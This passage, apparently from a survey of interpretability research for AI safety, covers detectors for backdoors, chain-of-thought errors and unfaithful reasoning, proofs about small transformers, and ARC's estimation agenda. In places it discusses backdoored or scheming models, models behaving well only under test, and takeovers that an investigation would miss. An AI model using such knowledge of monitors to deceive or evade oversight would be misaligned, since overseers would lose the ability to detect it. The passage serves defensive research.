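where corr is the correlation across the altered sets of weights *w*. A low score means that the trusted examples do little to account for the answer, and the detector flags the input. It doesn't need to know the right answer, because it measures the loss against the model's own.

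Keenan and colleagues mainly tested the method on *backdoors*, behaviours deliberately trained into a model that appear only when the input contains a trigger. On image classifiers, the method averaged 0.93 on the benchmark's rating for defences across seven kinds of attack and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was consistently above 0.98, even when the backdoors had been made hard to find in the activations.

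They argued that this might work because a backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact, or normal testing would reveal it. The backdoor should therefore depend mainly on changes to the weights that hardly affect the loss on trusted data, and the loss on backdoored inputs should vary separately from the loss on trusted data. This reasoning fits a planted backdoor better than a scheming model that uses the same planning machinery for honest work and for an attack.

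The method also had preliminary success at detecting images from outside the training distribution. This helps if any unfamiliar input is worth checking, but it may cause false alarms in a monitor that should let harmless unfamiliar inputs through.

### Learning the shape of a mistake

Developers who already have examples of failures can train a classifier to recognise them. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, did this with attribution graphs to test whether the graphs could reveal mistakes in a *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer.

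They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, built an attribution graph for the last token of each reasoning step, kept the parts that accounted for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and summarised the result in a few dozen numbers:

- Overall statistics, such as the number of active features and how confident the model was in its next token.
- Statistics about the nodes, such as their average activation, their influence on the output, and how many were in each layer.
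- Statistics about the connections, such as the density of the graph and the shortest path from an input token to the output.

The classifier received these numbers and a mark indicating whether the step was correct. It had no descriptions of features and no record of which individual features were active, though even an unlabelled circuit would normally contain that record. Two graphs built from entirely different features could therefore give it identical input.

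The researchers generated logic and arithmetic problems and added GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. A larger language model judged whether each step was correct. For the generated problems, a program also checked the steps, and the researchers kept only the steps on which the model and the program agreed. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a chain, since it is unclear whether a valid calculation based on a wrong number should count as correct.

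| Problems | Steps that were wrong | AUROC, graph classifier | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.529 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.542 |
| School mathematics in words | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.559 |

The other methods included several measures of the model's confidence, measures of how its activations changed from layer to layer, and probes on the activations. The graph classifier did best on all three kinds of problem.

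Even with the highest score, the classifier would raise many false alarms. To catch 95 percent of the wrong arithmetic steps, it also had to flag 37 percent of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 steps, it would catch about 114 of the 120 mistakes and raise about 3,660 false alarms. On the other two kinds of problem, it would flag about 80 percent of the correct steps.

The marks contain errors too. When people checked about 700 logic and arithmetic steps, they agreed with the larger model on 84 percent of them and with each other on 87 percent. Most disagreements were about steps after a first mistake, so the researchers excluded those steps. No program checked the word problems, so their marks depended on the larger model's judgement.

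The classifier got most of its information from how active and influential the nodes were, and comparatively little from how they connected, so it's a little misleading to say that it recognises the shape of a graph. When Zhao and colleagues removed the connection statistics, the AUROC for arithmetic fell only from 0.925 to 0.909. Removing the node statistics instead lowered it to 0.883, and removing the overall statistics, which include the model's confidence in its output, lowered it to 0.896.

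In a two-dimensional plot of the graph statistics, the wrong steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones. A classifier trained on examples marked as correct or wrong can learn the boundary of such a group. A detector that uses only trusted data, and looks for points far from the correct steps, might miss the mistakes. However, a two-dimensional plot can hide differences present in the full statistics.

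### Transfer between tasks

The classifier mostly learned to recognize mistakes on the kind of problem it was trained on. After training on arithmetic, it scored 0.570 on the word problems, while a simple measure based on the output logits scored 0.626. After training on logic, it scored 0.444 on the word problems, which is worse than guessing. The logic-trained classifier did better on arithmetic, at 0.696, but still scored below the best untrained method.

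Training on all three kinds together restored most of the performance, with scores of 0.652 for logic, 0.905 for arithmetic and 0.706 for word problems. One classifier can therefore learn several kinds of mistake if it has examples of each. Safety often requires catching a failure that nobody has collected examples of, and these results give little reason to expect the classifier to do so.

The timing of the graph affected the classifier's score less than the type of problem did. When the researchers built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being classified, the classifier still scored 0.860 on arithmetic. Some signs of a mistake were apparently present before the model wrote it, so a monitor might sometimes be able to intervene in time.

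Zhao and colleagues went back to using the meaning of features to correct mistakes. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and its most important statistics pointed to an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers traced this to one feature, which they associated with multiplication. Setting it to zero made the model add 7 first and reach the right answer, 147. In another case, they corrected a mistake by strengthening a multiplication feature. The classifier had detected the mistakes without feature names, but the researchers needed to know what the feature represented to form their hypothesis about what had gone wrong.

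### The same method on computer code

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, applied nearly the same method to programs written by Gemma-2-2B-it, a small model from Google. They used basic Python exercises and translated them into Java and C++. They built a graph for each line of code and trained a classifier to predict whether the line was correct.

One of their statistics measures how much of the computation the features don't explain. It divides the total influence of the graph's error nodes by the total influence of its features, so calculating it doesn't require interpreting any feature.

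| Language | Lines marked wrong | AUROC, graph classifier | AUROC, best other method | AUROC after training on another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18.4% | 0.799 | 0.514 | 0.532 to 0.554 |
| Java | 38.3% | 0.681 | 0.575 | 0.587 to 0.622 |
| C++ | 33.2% | 0.722 | 0.591 | 0.571 to 0.593 |

Most of the classifiers' advantage disappeared when the programming language changed, and on C++ the transferred classifiers were no better than the best method that needed no training. He and colleagues describe the transfer as robust because each result beat a simple measure of the model's confidence, but the table supports a more modest conclusion. The programs in the three languages solved equivalent tasks, so one might have expected more transfer here than between logic and word problems.

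The classifier may also have gained some of its accuracy by estimating how far down the program a line was. GPT-4o judged the programs and was told to mark every line after the first violation of the task's requirements as wrong, so late lines are wrong more often than early ones. Late lines also come after more text, which tends to increase the number of active features in the graph, and the classifier uses that number as an input. Its score on Python rose from about 0.80 to almost 0.92 as the programs became longer. Such a shortcut could produce this rise, but longer programs may also contain more evidence of real mistakes. The comparison did not include a baseline that used only the line number, which would help to separate these explanations.

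Of the methods compared, only the graph classifier was trained on marked lines. The results show that the graphs contain information about correctness, or something associated with it, but not that a classifier trained on ordinary activations would have done worse.

He and colleagues also used a named feature to correct a coding error. In a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list, the model wrote "high = mid" instead of "high = mid - 1", a mistake that can make the program run forever. The researchers traced the mistake to a feature in the middle layers that they interpreted as a "greedy matching" rule. When they set the feature to zero, the model wrote the correct line.

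### Reasoning that doesn't match the computation

A chain of thought can be correct and still give a false account of how the model reached its answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect this by comparing the written reasoning with attribution graphs. Detecting false accounts is closer to a safety problem than finding arithmetic mistakes, because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning need to know whether they can rely on that reasoning.

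They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and four sets of questions, covering logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. Human annotators had marked each chain as faithful or unfaithful. Their detector works in four steps:

1. In each sentence, it selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what came next.
2. It builds a small attribution graph around those tokens, and a neural network converts the graph into a list of numbers.
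3. It makes a second list for the same sentence from the model's ordinary activations in one layer.
4. It links the sentences into two larger graphs, one for each kind of list, and measures how different the two graphs are.

The measure finds the best match between the sentences of the two graphs. In simplified form, it is

distance = α × (difference in connections) + (1 − α) × (difference in content),

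with α between 0 and 1. During training, the detector learns to make the distance small for chains marked faithful and large for those marked unfaithful.

The detector was right on 69 percent of the logic chains and on 77 or 78 percent of the others. A language model that judged the written reasoning was right on 53 percent of the logic chains and 61 percent of those about misconceptions. The graph detector's lead was smaller on algebra and biomedicine, at between 3 and 8 percentage points. Shen and colleagues also ran Zhao and colleagues' method, which was right on 68 percent of the chains about misconceptions and 63 percent of the algebra chains but ran out of memory on the other two sets.

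Removing the neural network that encoded the attribution graphs reduced the detector's accuracy by 7 to 13 points. The network's learned summary may retain useful structure that Zhao and colleagues' fixed statistics lost, although the two detectors also differ in many other ways.

Detectors varied in how well they transferred to new sets of questions. Shen and colleagues divided each detector's score on a new set by the score of a detector trained on that set. They used F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A detector trained on biomedicine did slightly better on logic than the detector trained on logic, with a ratio of 1.036. Most transfers to or from algebra had a ratio below 0.5.

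This detector can partly diagnose an unfaithful chain even if nobody knows what any node in the attribution graphs represents. When a chain justified an answer the model had already reached, most of the extra distance came from the content of the sentences. When the steps looked reasonable individually but didn't connect properly to the question or the answer, more of the distance came from the connections.

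However, the distance measures dishonesty at most indirectly. The annotators judged faithfulness by signs they could observe, and training adjusted the detector to reproduce those judgements, so it might have learned any difference that happened to predict them. Human interpretation enters through the annotators' criteria rather than through labels on the nodes, and a mistake in the criteria would carry over to the detector.

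Smaller studies give mixed evidence on how much a graph's structure reveals by itself. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers about images and found average differences in measures such as the depth of paths through the graph. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studied 57 language model failures, 23 of them with detailed graphs, and found no single structural measure that sorted them into clear groups. Two groups can differ on average and still overlap too much for a monitor to tell individual cases apart.

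### Graphs compared with simple probes

A linear probe is a much cheaper way to use the same kind of marked examples. It takes a model's activations *a* at some layer and calculates

score = *w* · *a* + *b*,

where training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Like the graph classifiers, it doesn't require a description of any node. People supply the meaning when they decide which examples to mark as bad.

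Zhao and colleagues' comparison appears to favour graphs strongly. Their linear probes scored between 0.529 and 0.559, barely better than guessing, while a linear classifier using the graph statistics scored 0.764 on logic, 0.895 on arithmetic and 0.738 on word problems. Since both methods were linear, the advantage came from the information in the graphs rather than from a more complicated classifier.

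But the probes were suspiciously weak. The researchers tried every layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of examples. For logic and word problems, this was the embedding layer, which represents the tokens before the model does any further computation. Information about a mistake should be easier to find in later layers, so the probes probably missed information that was available there.

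The probes may have done worse partly because they had few mistakes to learn from. The logic data contained only about 250 wrong steps, and a probe on this model has 4,096 weights to fit, while the graph classifier had a few dozen inputs. The graph classifier also had information from every layer and the model's confidence in its output, whereas each probe had only the average activations from a single layer. A fairer test would give a probe several layers and the same measures of confidence. The studies of code and of unfaithful reasoning did not compare graphs with a trained linear probe, so the evidence that graphs do better than probes comes from one paper on one model.

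Probes also have problems with transfer. In the Alice and Bob experiments, Johnston and colleagues trained one to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to look for Bob. It averaged 0.642 on Mistral, well below the detectors that measured distance from trusted data. The idea came from work at Anthropic, where similar probes had been much better at catching models trained to misbehave after a trigger. Bob's faulty rules involve no deception, and the model may not represent them as misconceptions either.

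Attribution graphs may also help researchers understand when a probe will work. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) built these graphs for the concepts that probes were meant to detect, such as sentiment and truthfulness, in two small language models. The graphs had a different structure at layers where the probes were accurate than at layers where they were inaccurate. If this holds more widely, a program could use the structure to choose a layer for a probe, again without naming the features.

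Probes require much less computation than attribution graphs. A probe adds one short calculation to activations the model has already produced, while an attribution graph requires extra passes through the model and a trained substitute for its MLP blocks. Zhao et al. consider their method too computationally demanding for routine checks. He et al. skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. Shen et al. used roughly half the memory of Zhao et al.'s method by tracing only selected tokens, but still had to build a graph for every sentence. For now, it would make more sense to run a probe or a distance measure on everything and build graphs only for the cases it flags.

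## Explanations written for a proof checker or an algorithm

A monitor can check inputs only as they arrive. For rare, severe failures, developers would rather know before deployment how a model behaves across all the inputs it might receive. Testing on a sample of inputs is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in a billion. Some researchers therefore try to prove limits on this behaviour, or estimate it, from the model's weights. In both cases a program uses the explanation, so people don't need to be able to read it.

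### Proving that a small transformer is accurate

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP block, and was trained from a different random starting point. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of all possible sequences.

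The researchers wanted to prove statements of the form

average score of the model ≥ *b*,

where an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy but takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion, and each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by more than 64. At the other extreme is the trivial proof, that any model is right at least 0 percent of the time. It takes no work and says nothing useful.

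To find proofs between these extremes, the researchers studied how the models worked. The attention head gave about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the number one below it, and then copied whatever it attended to. The order of the sequence hardly mattered.

Facts like these reduce the number of cases to check. In the sequence 12, 40, 25, 7, the model answers at the last position, so the proof has to account for the 7 as well as the right answer, 40. Gross and colleagues showed that the model is right on this sequence if it is right on every sequence that keeps 40 and the final 7 and fills the remaining places with copies of one number from the original, such as 12, 40, 12, 7. A program therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, and the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The researchers call this the cubic proof. Even shorter proofs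 cover two numbers at a time and use the worst case for the rest.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

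The cubic proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. Beyond that, even small reductions in arithmetic cause large losses of accuracy.

The last column measures how much of the model a proof leaves unexplained, by counting the values someone would still have to look up to know the model's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. For brute force, these are the scores for each of the 64 possible outputs on each of the 16.8 million sequences. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained. The parts the researchers failed to shorten also seemed to be parts they didn't understand, such as exactly how the model's weights carried out the copying.

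Understanding could also improve a guarantee without making the proof longer, as with the averaging trick in the table. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two parts of a model add to its score, and both depend on a value *y* that is either 0 or 1. The first part adds 10*y*. The second adds 10(1 − *y*), plus noise between −1 and 1 that depends on something else. The total is never below 9. A program that finds the worst case for each part separately will use *y* = 0 for the first and *y* = 1 for the second, and prove only that the total is at least −1. If it first moves the second part's average for each *y* into the first part, the first part becomes 10 whatever *y* is. Only the noise is left in the second part, so the program can prove that the total is at least 9. Gross and colleagues could see where to use this trick because they knew which parts of the model varied with which inputs.

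People used labels such as "copies the number it attends to" to find these proofs, but the proofs don't depend on the labels. Each proof contains a general theorem that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates the accuracy of any model with this architecture, and a record of that calculation for one model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation, however it was produced, by turning it into a verifier program and measuring how tight the resulting bound is and how much compute it takes. In principle, researchers could grade an unlabelled explanation this way. A person still has to specify what counts as a correct answer, which here is the largest number.

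### Why the guarantees become loose

A proof has to hold even if the parts of a network that its explanation omits take the most damaging values possible, whereas ablation replaces them with average or resampled values. This difference matters most when there are many small errors. If 10,000 unrelated errors are each either +1 or −1, their sum is usually around 100 in size, but a proof that can't establish that they are unrelated has to allow for a sum of 10,000.

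Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer model. The model calculates its attention scores by multiplying several matrices. One direction in the product was about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only that direction caused little error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspected that there is often no short, readable reason why random errors don't build up from layer to layer.

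Large models have many more layers and components in which this can happen. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. It considers proof too strict a standard, because a proof must account for every possible interaction between parts of the network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question.

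### Assuming no structure until someone points it out

We can easily estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random. Proving it is much harder, because a proof has to rule out every hidden pattern. ARC wants to reason about networks using such estimates instead of proofs. A *heuristic explanation* starts by treating the parts of a network as unrelated, then adds the relationships that someone has pointed out. An algorithm uses the explanation to produce a best guess, which can change when someone points out more structure.

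The algorithm is the heuristic estimator G, which Christiano and colleagues also used to define a mechanistic anomaly. They compare G to a proof checker, which accepts or rejects a proposed proof but doesn't have to find one. G likewise depends on the arguments it is given.

Their example is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, G should treat each as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The average is 4.5, so its estimate for the sum of all 20 is 90. An argument then proves that the digit for √101 is 5, and the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, so the estimate returns to 90. Once G has an argument for every digit, it returns the exact answer, 78.

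Nobody has built an estimator that works for mathematical quantities in general, and even narrow cases can be hard. Christiano and colleagues proved that it is #P-hard to compute an accurate estimator with a simple linear form for the average product of a set of correlated normal variables. This means the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic formula. Approximately accurate estimates are feasible under some assumptions.

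ARC has written a heuristic explanation for the transformer that finds the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates come much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees do. The disadvantage for safety is that an estimate can be wrong if it overlooks some structure, whereas a proof's guarantee would be looser but still true. If a model's bad behaviour depends on a relationship that nobody has pointed out, the estimate may be reassuring because it leaves that relationship out.

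### Counting the surprises

ARC needed a way to tell a good heuristic explanation from a bad one without relying on whether a person finds it satisfying. Its answer is *surprise accounting*, which measures everything in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Each free choice between two equally likely options in an explanation counts as one bit. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be given only the explanation.

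ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed into a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs has an even chance of being TRUE and so carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits.

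The simplest improvement is to notice that the final gate is an OR. This costs one bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so the total becomes

1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.

There is also a pattern in the NOT gates. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. Paired signals therefore tend to disagree. Their correlation is −1 in the first layer and halves with each layer, because so far the explanation treats the choice between AND and OR as random. By the final gate it is −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE to

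0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

Describing the pattern takes 15 more bits, one for each pair, which brings the cost of the explanation to 16. The total is

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

This hardly improves on the previous explanation, because 15 bits of description saved only slightly more than 15 bits of surprise.

In the last pattern, each AND gate in the top half is paired with an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa. The bottom half therefore always computes the opposite of the top half, and "something or its opposite" is always true. The seven pairs of gates add seven bits, for a total of 23, and no surprise remains.

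| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

A person can understand this explanation, but that doesn't affect its score, which depends only on how many choices the explanation makes and how well they predict the output. ARC can also judge whether an explanation is complete by comparing its total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For example, if a network has memorised a list of facts, a table of those facts may be the best explanation available.

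ARC hoped to automate the process by writing a generic explanation with adjustable parameters and using gradient descent to reduce the explanation's total surprise while the network trained.

### Matching random sampling

In 2025 ARC settled on a more concrete aim, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out. Suppose developers have a model *M* and a *catastrophe detector* *C*, a program that outputs 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They want to know the probability of a catastrophe on some distribution of inputs *D*:

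average over inputs *x* from *D* of *C*(*M*(*x*)).

If they could estimate this well, they could train the model to make it smaller, while a second program adjusted *D* to make catastrophes more likely. Running the model on random inputs and counting catastrophes won't give a good estimate if catastrophes are rare enough, because the count will almost always be zero.

ARC illustrates how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three separate events all occur, that each has a probability of one in a million, and that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

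10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Confirming this by sampling whole catastrophes would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while sampling the three events separately takes around three million. Separate sampling is enough only if the explanation is right that the events are independent. If they always happened together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

ARC turned the aim into a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. For every network architecture, it proposes, there is an estimator with four inputs:

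- θ, the network's weights
- π, an explanation of the network, at most about as long as θ
- *c*, a context that specifies which question to answer about the network
- ε, a tolerance, which is smaller for more accurate estimates.

Suppose one run of the network takes time *T*. Averaging 1/ε² random samples takes time *T*/ε², and the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. The conjecture says that for any weights there is an explanation with which the estimator does at least as well:

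time ≤ constant × *T*/ε²

average over *c* of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average over *c* of the variance.

With ε at 0.01, for example, the estimator gets about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network. The context is included because, if there were only one question, the explanation could just state the answer.

The estimator also has to be *mechanistic*, a term the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not formally defined. ARC's Michael Winer explains it as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes *n* bits as input, and the explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 when *n* is large, because the runs show the output for only those 100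 inputs and there is no structural reason to expect the same from the others. This would be a strange way to treat most programs, but it suits a model that might behave well only when it recognises a test. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects that there is a short explanation of why, and an estimator given that explanation can return 1.

In some cases no explanation could do much better than sampling. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs, only the first ten matter, and it happens to output 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation can include the fact that only ten inputs matter, but there is no structural reason for the 49 percent, so the estimator has to check the combinations. ARC therefore aims to match sampling in every case. It expects to beat sampling by a wide margin on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but this is a hope that the principle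 wouldn't guarantee.

### An explanation as large as the network

ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations. It writes that an explanation could be as large as the network and "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". Such an explanation would be far harder to understand than a circuit without labels, which is at least much smaller than the model. ARC contrasts its goal, a full understanding by an algorithm, with the partial human understanding that most interpretability research seeks.

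A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked what this would mean for a program that plays chess. Christiano answered that the explanation would never produce the statement that the program isn't trying to win, because the word "trying" wouldn't appear in any output. But people could ask how likely the program was to win from a given position, and the estimate would be lower in games where it wasn't trying. The explanation would include the mechanisms through which trying raises the chance of winning. It couldn't teach anyone the rules of chess, but someone who already had the rules could use it to estimate how often the program would attempt an illegal move.

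People who know what to ask could therefore use an unreadable explanation to answer precise questions about a model's behaviour, including some they can't answer in practice by sampling.

However, it would offer weaker assurance than a compact proof. Anyone with a proof checker can confirm a proof, but ARC deliberately does not require its estimator to check that the explanation is true. For example, a training procedure might try many random networks and keep one whose average output is unusually high by chance. A program that monitored the training could record this, but it couldn't give a short argument that the estimator could verify from the weights, so the estimator would have to accept the record without verifying it. People's confidence would depend on how accurate the program that writes the explanations had been, on average, over many training runs.

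That program is also essential because an explanation is useless if nobody can find it. In a second version of the conjecture, the program builds the explanation while the network trains and takes about as long as the training does. This would double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe. Winer gives a reason for watching the training instead of studying the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless.

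### Someone still has to define a catastrophe

The estimator needs no labels on the network's parts, but it needs the catastrophe detector. ARC suggests building one from language models that carefully check whether an output is suspicious. People would have to decide what those models should look for and whether to trust their results. If *M* is more capable than *C*, it may produce catastrophic outputs that *C* doesn't flag. Even a perfect estimate of how often *C* flags an output would then be falsely reassuring. ARC treats this as a separate problem from estimation.

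Christiano suggests asking the estimator how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. This fails if the model could take over in a way that an investigation wouldn't reveal. The question would then have to refer to the causes of people's observations as well as the observations, which is the old problem of the diamond and the camera. Christiano has some ideas about this but describes them as far from complete.

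Winer writes that ARC's plan requires, among other things, a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs are. One difficulty is that the function must distinguish making the world better from making the user believe it is better. Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. Another reader of Christiano's announcement objected that the weights determine what a model computes but not which differences in the computation matter to people. The same action can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another. A different reader asked what would ensure that a safety property kept its intended meaning once it became part of a training objective. Christiano replied that ARC is for now explaining computations, where the meaning is precise, and will move on to observable events later.

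The distribution of inputs also comes from outside the network. As Winer points out, no analysis of the weights can show how often people ask for homework help. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples because nature, unlike a model's weights, hasn't been optimised to look good to people.

### Networks that have learned nothing

The strongest results so far are for networks with random weights. ARC had earlier compared several methods for estimating low probabilities, and the talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods that looked inside the model beat naive sampling. ARC then moved to simpler networks where it could prove more.

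*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, *cumulant propagation*, for estimating the average output of a particular random network without running it on any input. The method summarizes the distribution of each layer's activations using their means, how they vary together, and higher-order cumulants, which measure how the distribution departs from a normal one. It starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate summary for each layer from the summary of the layer before.

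For networks of a fixed depth, they proved that the best version reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε², where *n* is the number of neurons in a layer, compared with *n*²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small ε. The experiments used ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Measured in arithmetic operations, with 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. In running time, the algorithm is often slower than sampling, because ARC hasn't tried to optimise the code.

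The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues changed the network's last step so that it output 1 only when a value exceeded a threshold, which made the average output a small probability. With roughly the arithmetic needed for 5,695 samples, their algorithm had a relative error below 30 percent for probabilities around one in 570,000. Sampling with the same amount of arithmetic would usually find no outputs of 1, and was less accurate than guessing zero.

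They also used the estimates to train one small network to imitate another, so that training could in principle account for a dangerous event that never appeared in a sample. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method's guarantees apply only to random networks and training makes the weights less random.

A related ARC paper, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, describes an algorithm for estimating the average of a product of many random factors, such as the probability that a random assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a random logic formula. The algorithm multiplies in one clause at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the information most likely to affect the final average. The paper reports that it roughly matches or beats sampling on such formulas and on one geometric problem,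 but is further behind on the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers.

All of these problems have random parameters, so there is no learned structure and the estimator needs no explanation. The results therefore support the claim that an algorithm can predict a network's behaviour from its weights, but they don't test whether anyone can find an explanation of something a network has learned, which would include deception if a model engages in it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much more difficult. In a trained network, a few specific high-order relationships may matter a great deal, and the current algorithm would leave them out. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but no full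 solution, on two-layer networks with a trained second layer.

ARC has since launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms, again for random networks.

### Small trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, shows how hard the next step is. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that take in a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

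The smallest network ARC discusses has ten parameters and reads two numbers. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC derived this rate from the weights with a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The surprise accounting was:

- 14 bits for checking the signs and sizes of the weights
- 4 bits for checking which of two coefficients was larger in four regions of the input space
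- about 22 bits for finding that two coefficients were almost equal in each of two other regions.

The total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied, so ARC considers this network fully understood. A similar analysis more or less worked for a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input. Checking region by region can't scale much further, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

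The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. The researchers found some clear features among its 16 hidden neurons. One neuron holds roughly the largest number seen before the latest one, another holds the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum, and three more have related functions. The researchers also built a network by hand that uses the same idea and is right 99 percent of the time.

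Most of the other 11 neurons had too many connections to interpret in this way, and errors in the approximate descriptions mattered more as the neurons became more complicated. The researchers had good labels for part of the network and a plausible account of its strategy, but they couldn't use them to estimate the network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. ARC doesn't yet have an adequate explanation of this 432-parameter network, readable or not. It has set the estimation problem as an open challenge and says it would consider a solution a major research breakthrough.

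Later that year, Christiano wrote in the discussion of his return to ARC that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be a huge milestone. A reader replied by summarizing a method said to calculate the 432-parameter network's exact accuracy from its weights. The code was private, so outsiders couldn't check whether the method met the challenge. Winer had written in June that ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial problem whose explanation has to point out structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

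### Can anyone find the explanations?

The former ARC researcher who doubted the plans for anomaly detection had a more basic doubt about whether explanations could be found at all. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments, but nobody has created a formal language for them like the ones that exist for proofs. The researcher found the prospect of creating one frightening, and thought ARC's attempts hadn't got very far.

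A second objection is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of events in American politics, so researchers explaining the model have to accept this as a fact about the data. But if they also accept "the model behaves well when people ask it to" as a fact about the data, they will miss the deception that the explanation was meant to reveal. The researcher who raised the objection saw no clear way to decide which facts to accept.

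An automated search also needs a criterion for what is worth explaining. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its computing time rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything related to deception. If it accepts shallow explanations, it might stop too soon. The problem is harder when a model relies on people or on tools such as a Python interpreter or a search engine, because a full explanation of the model's success would have to cover how those work too.

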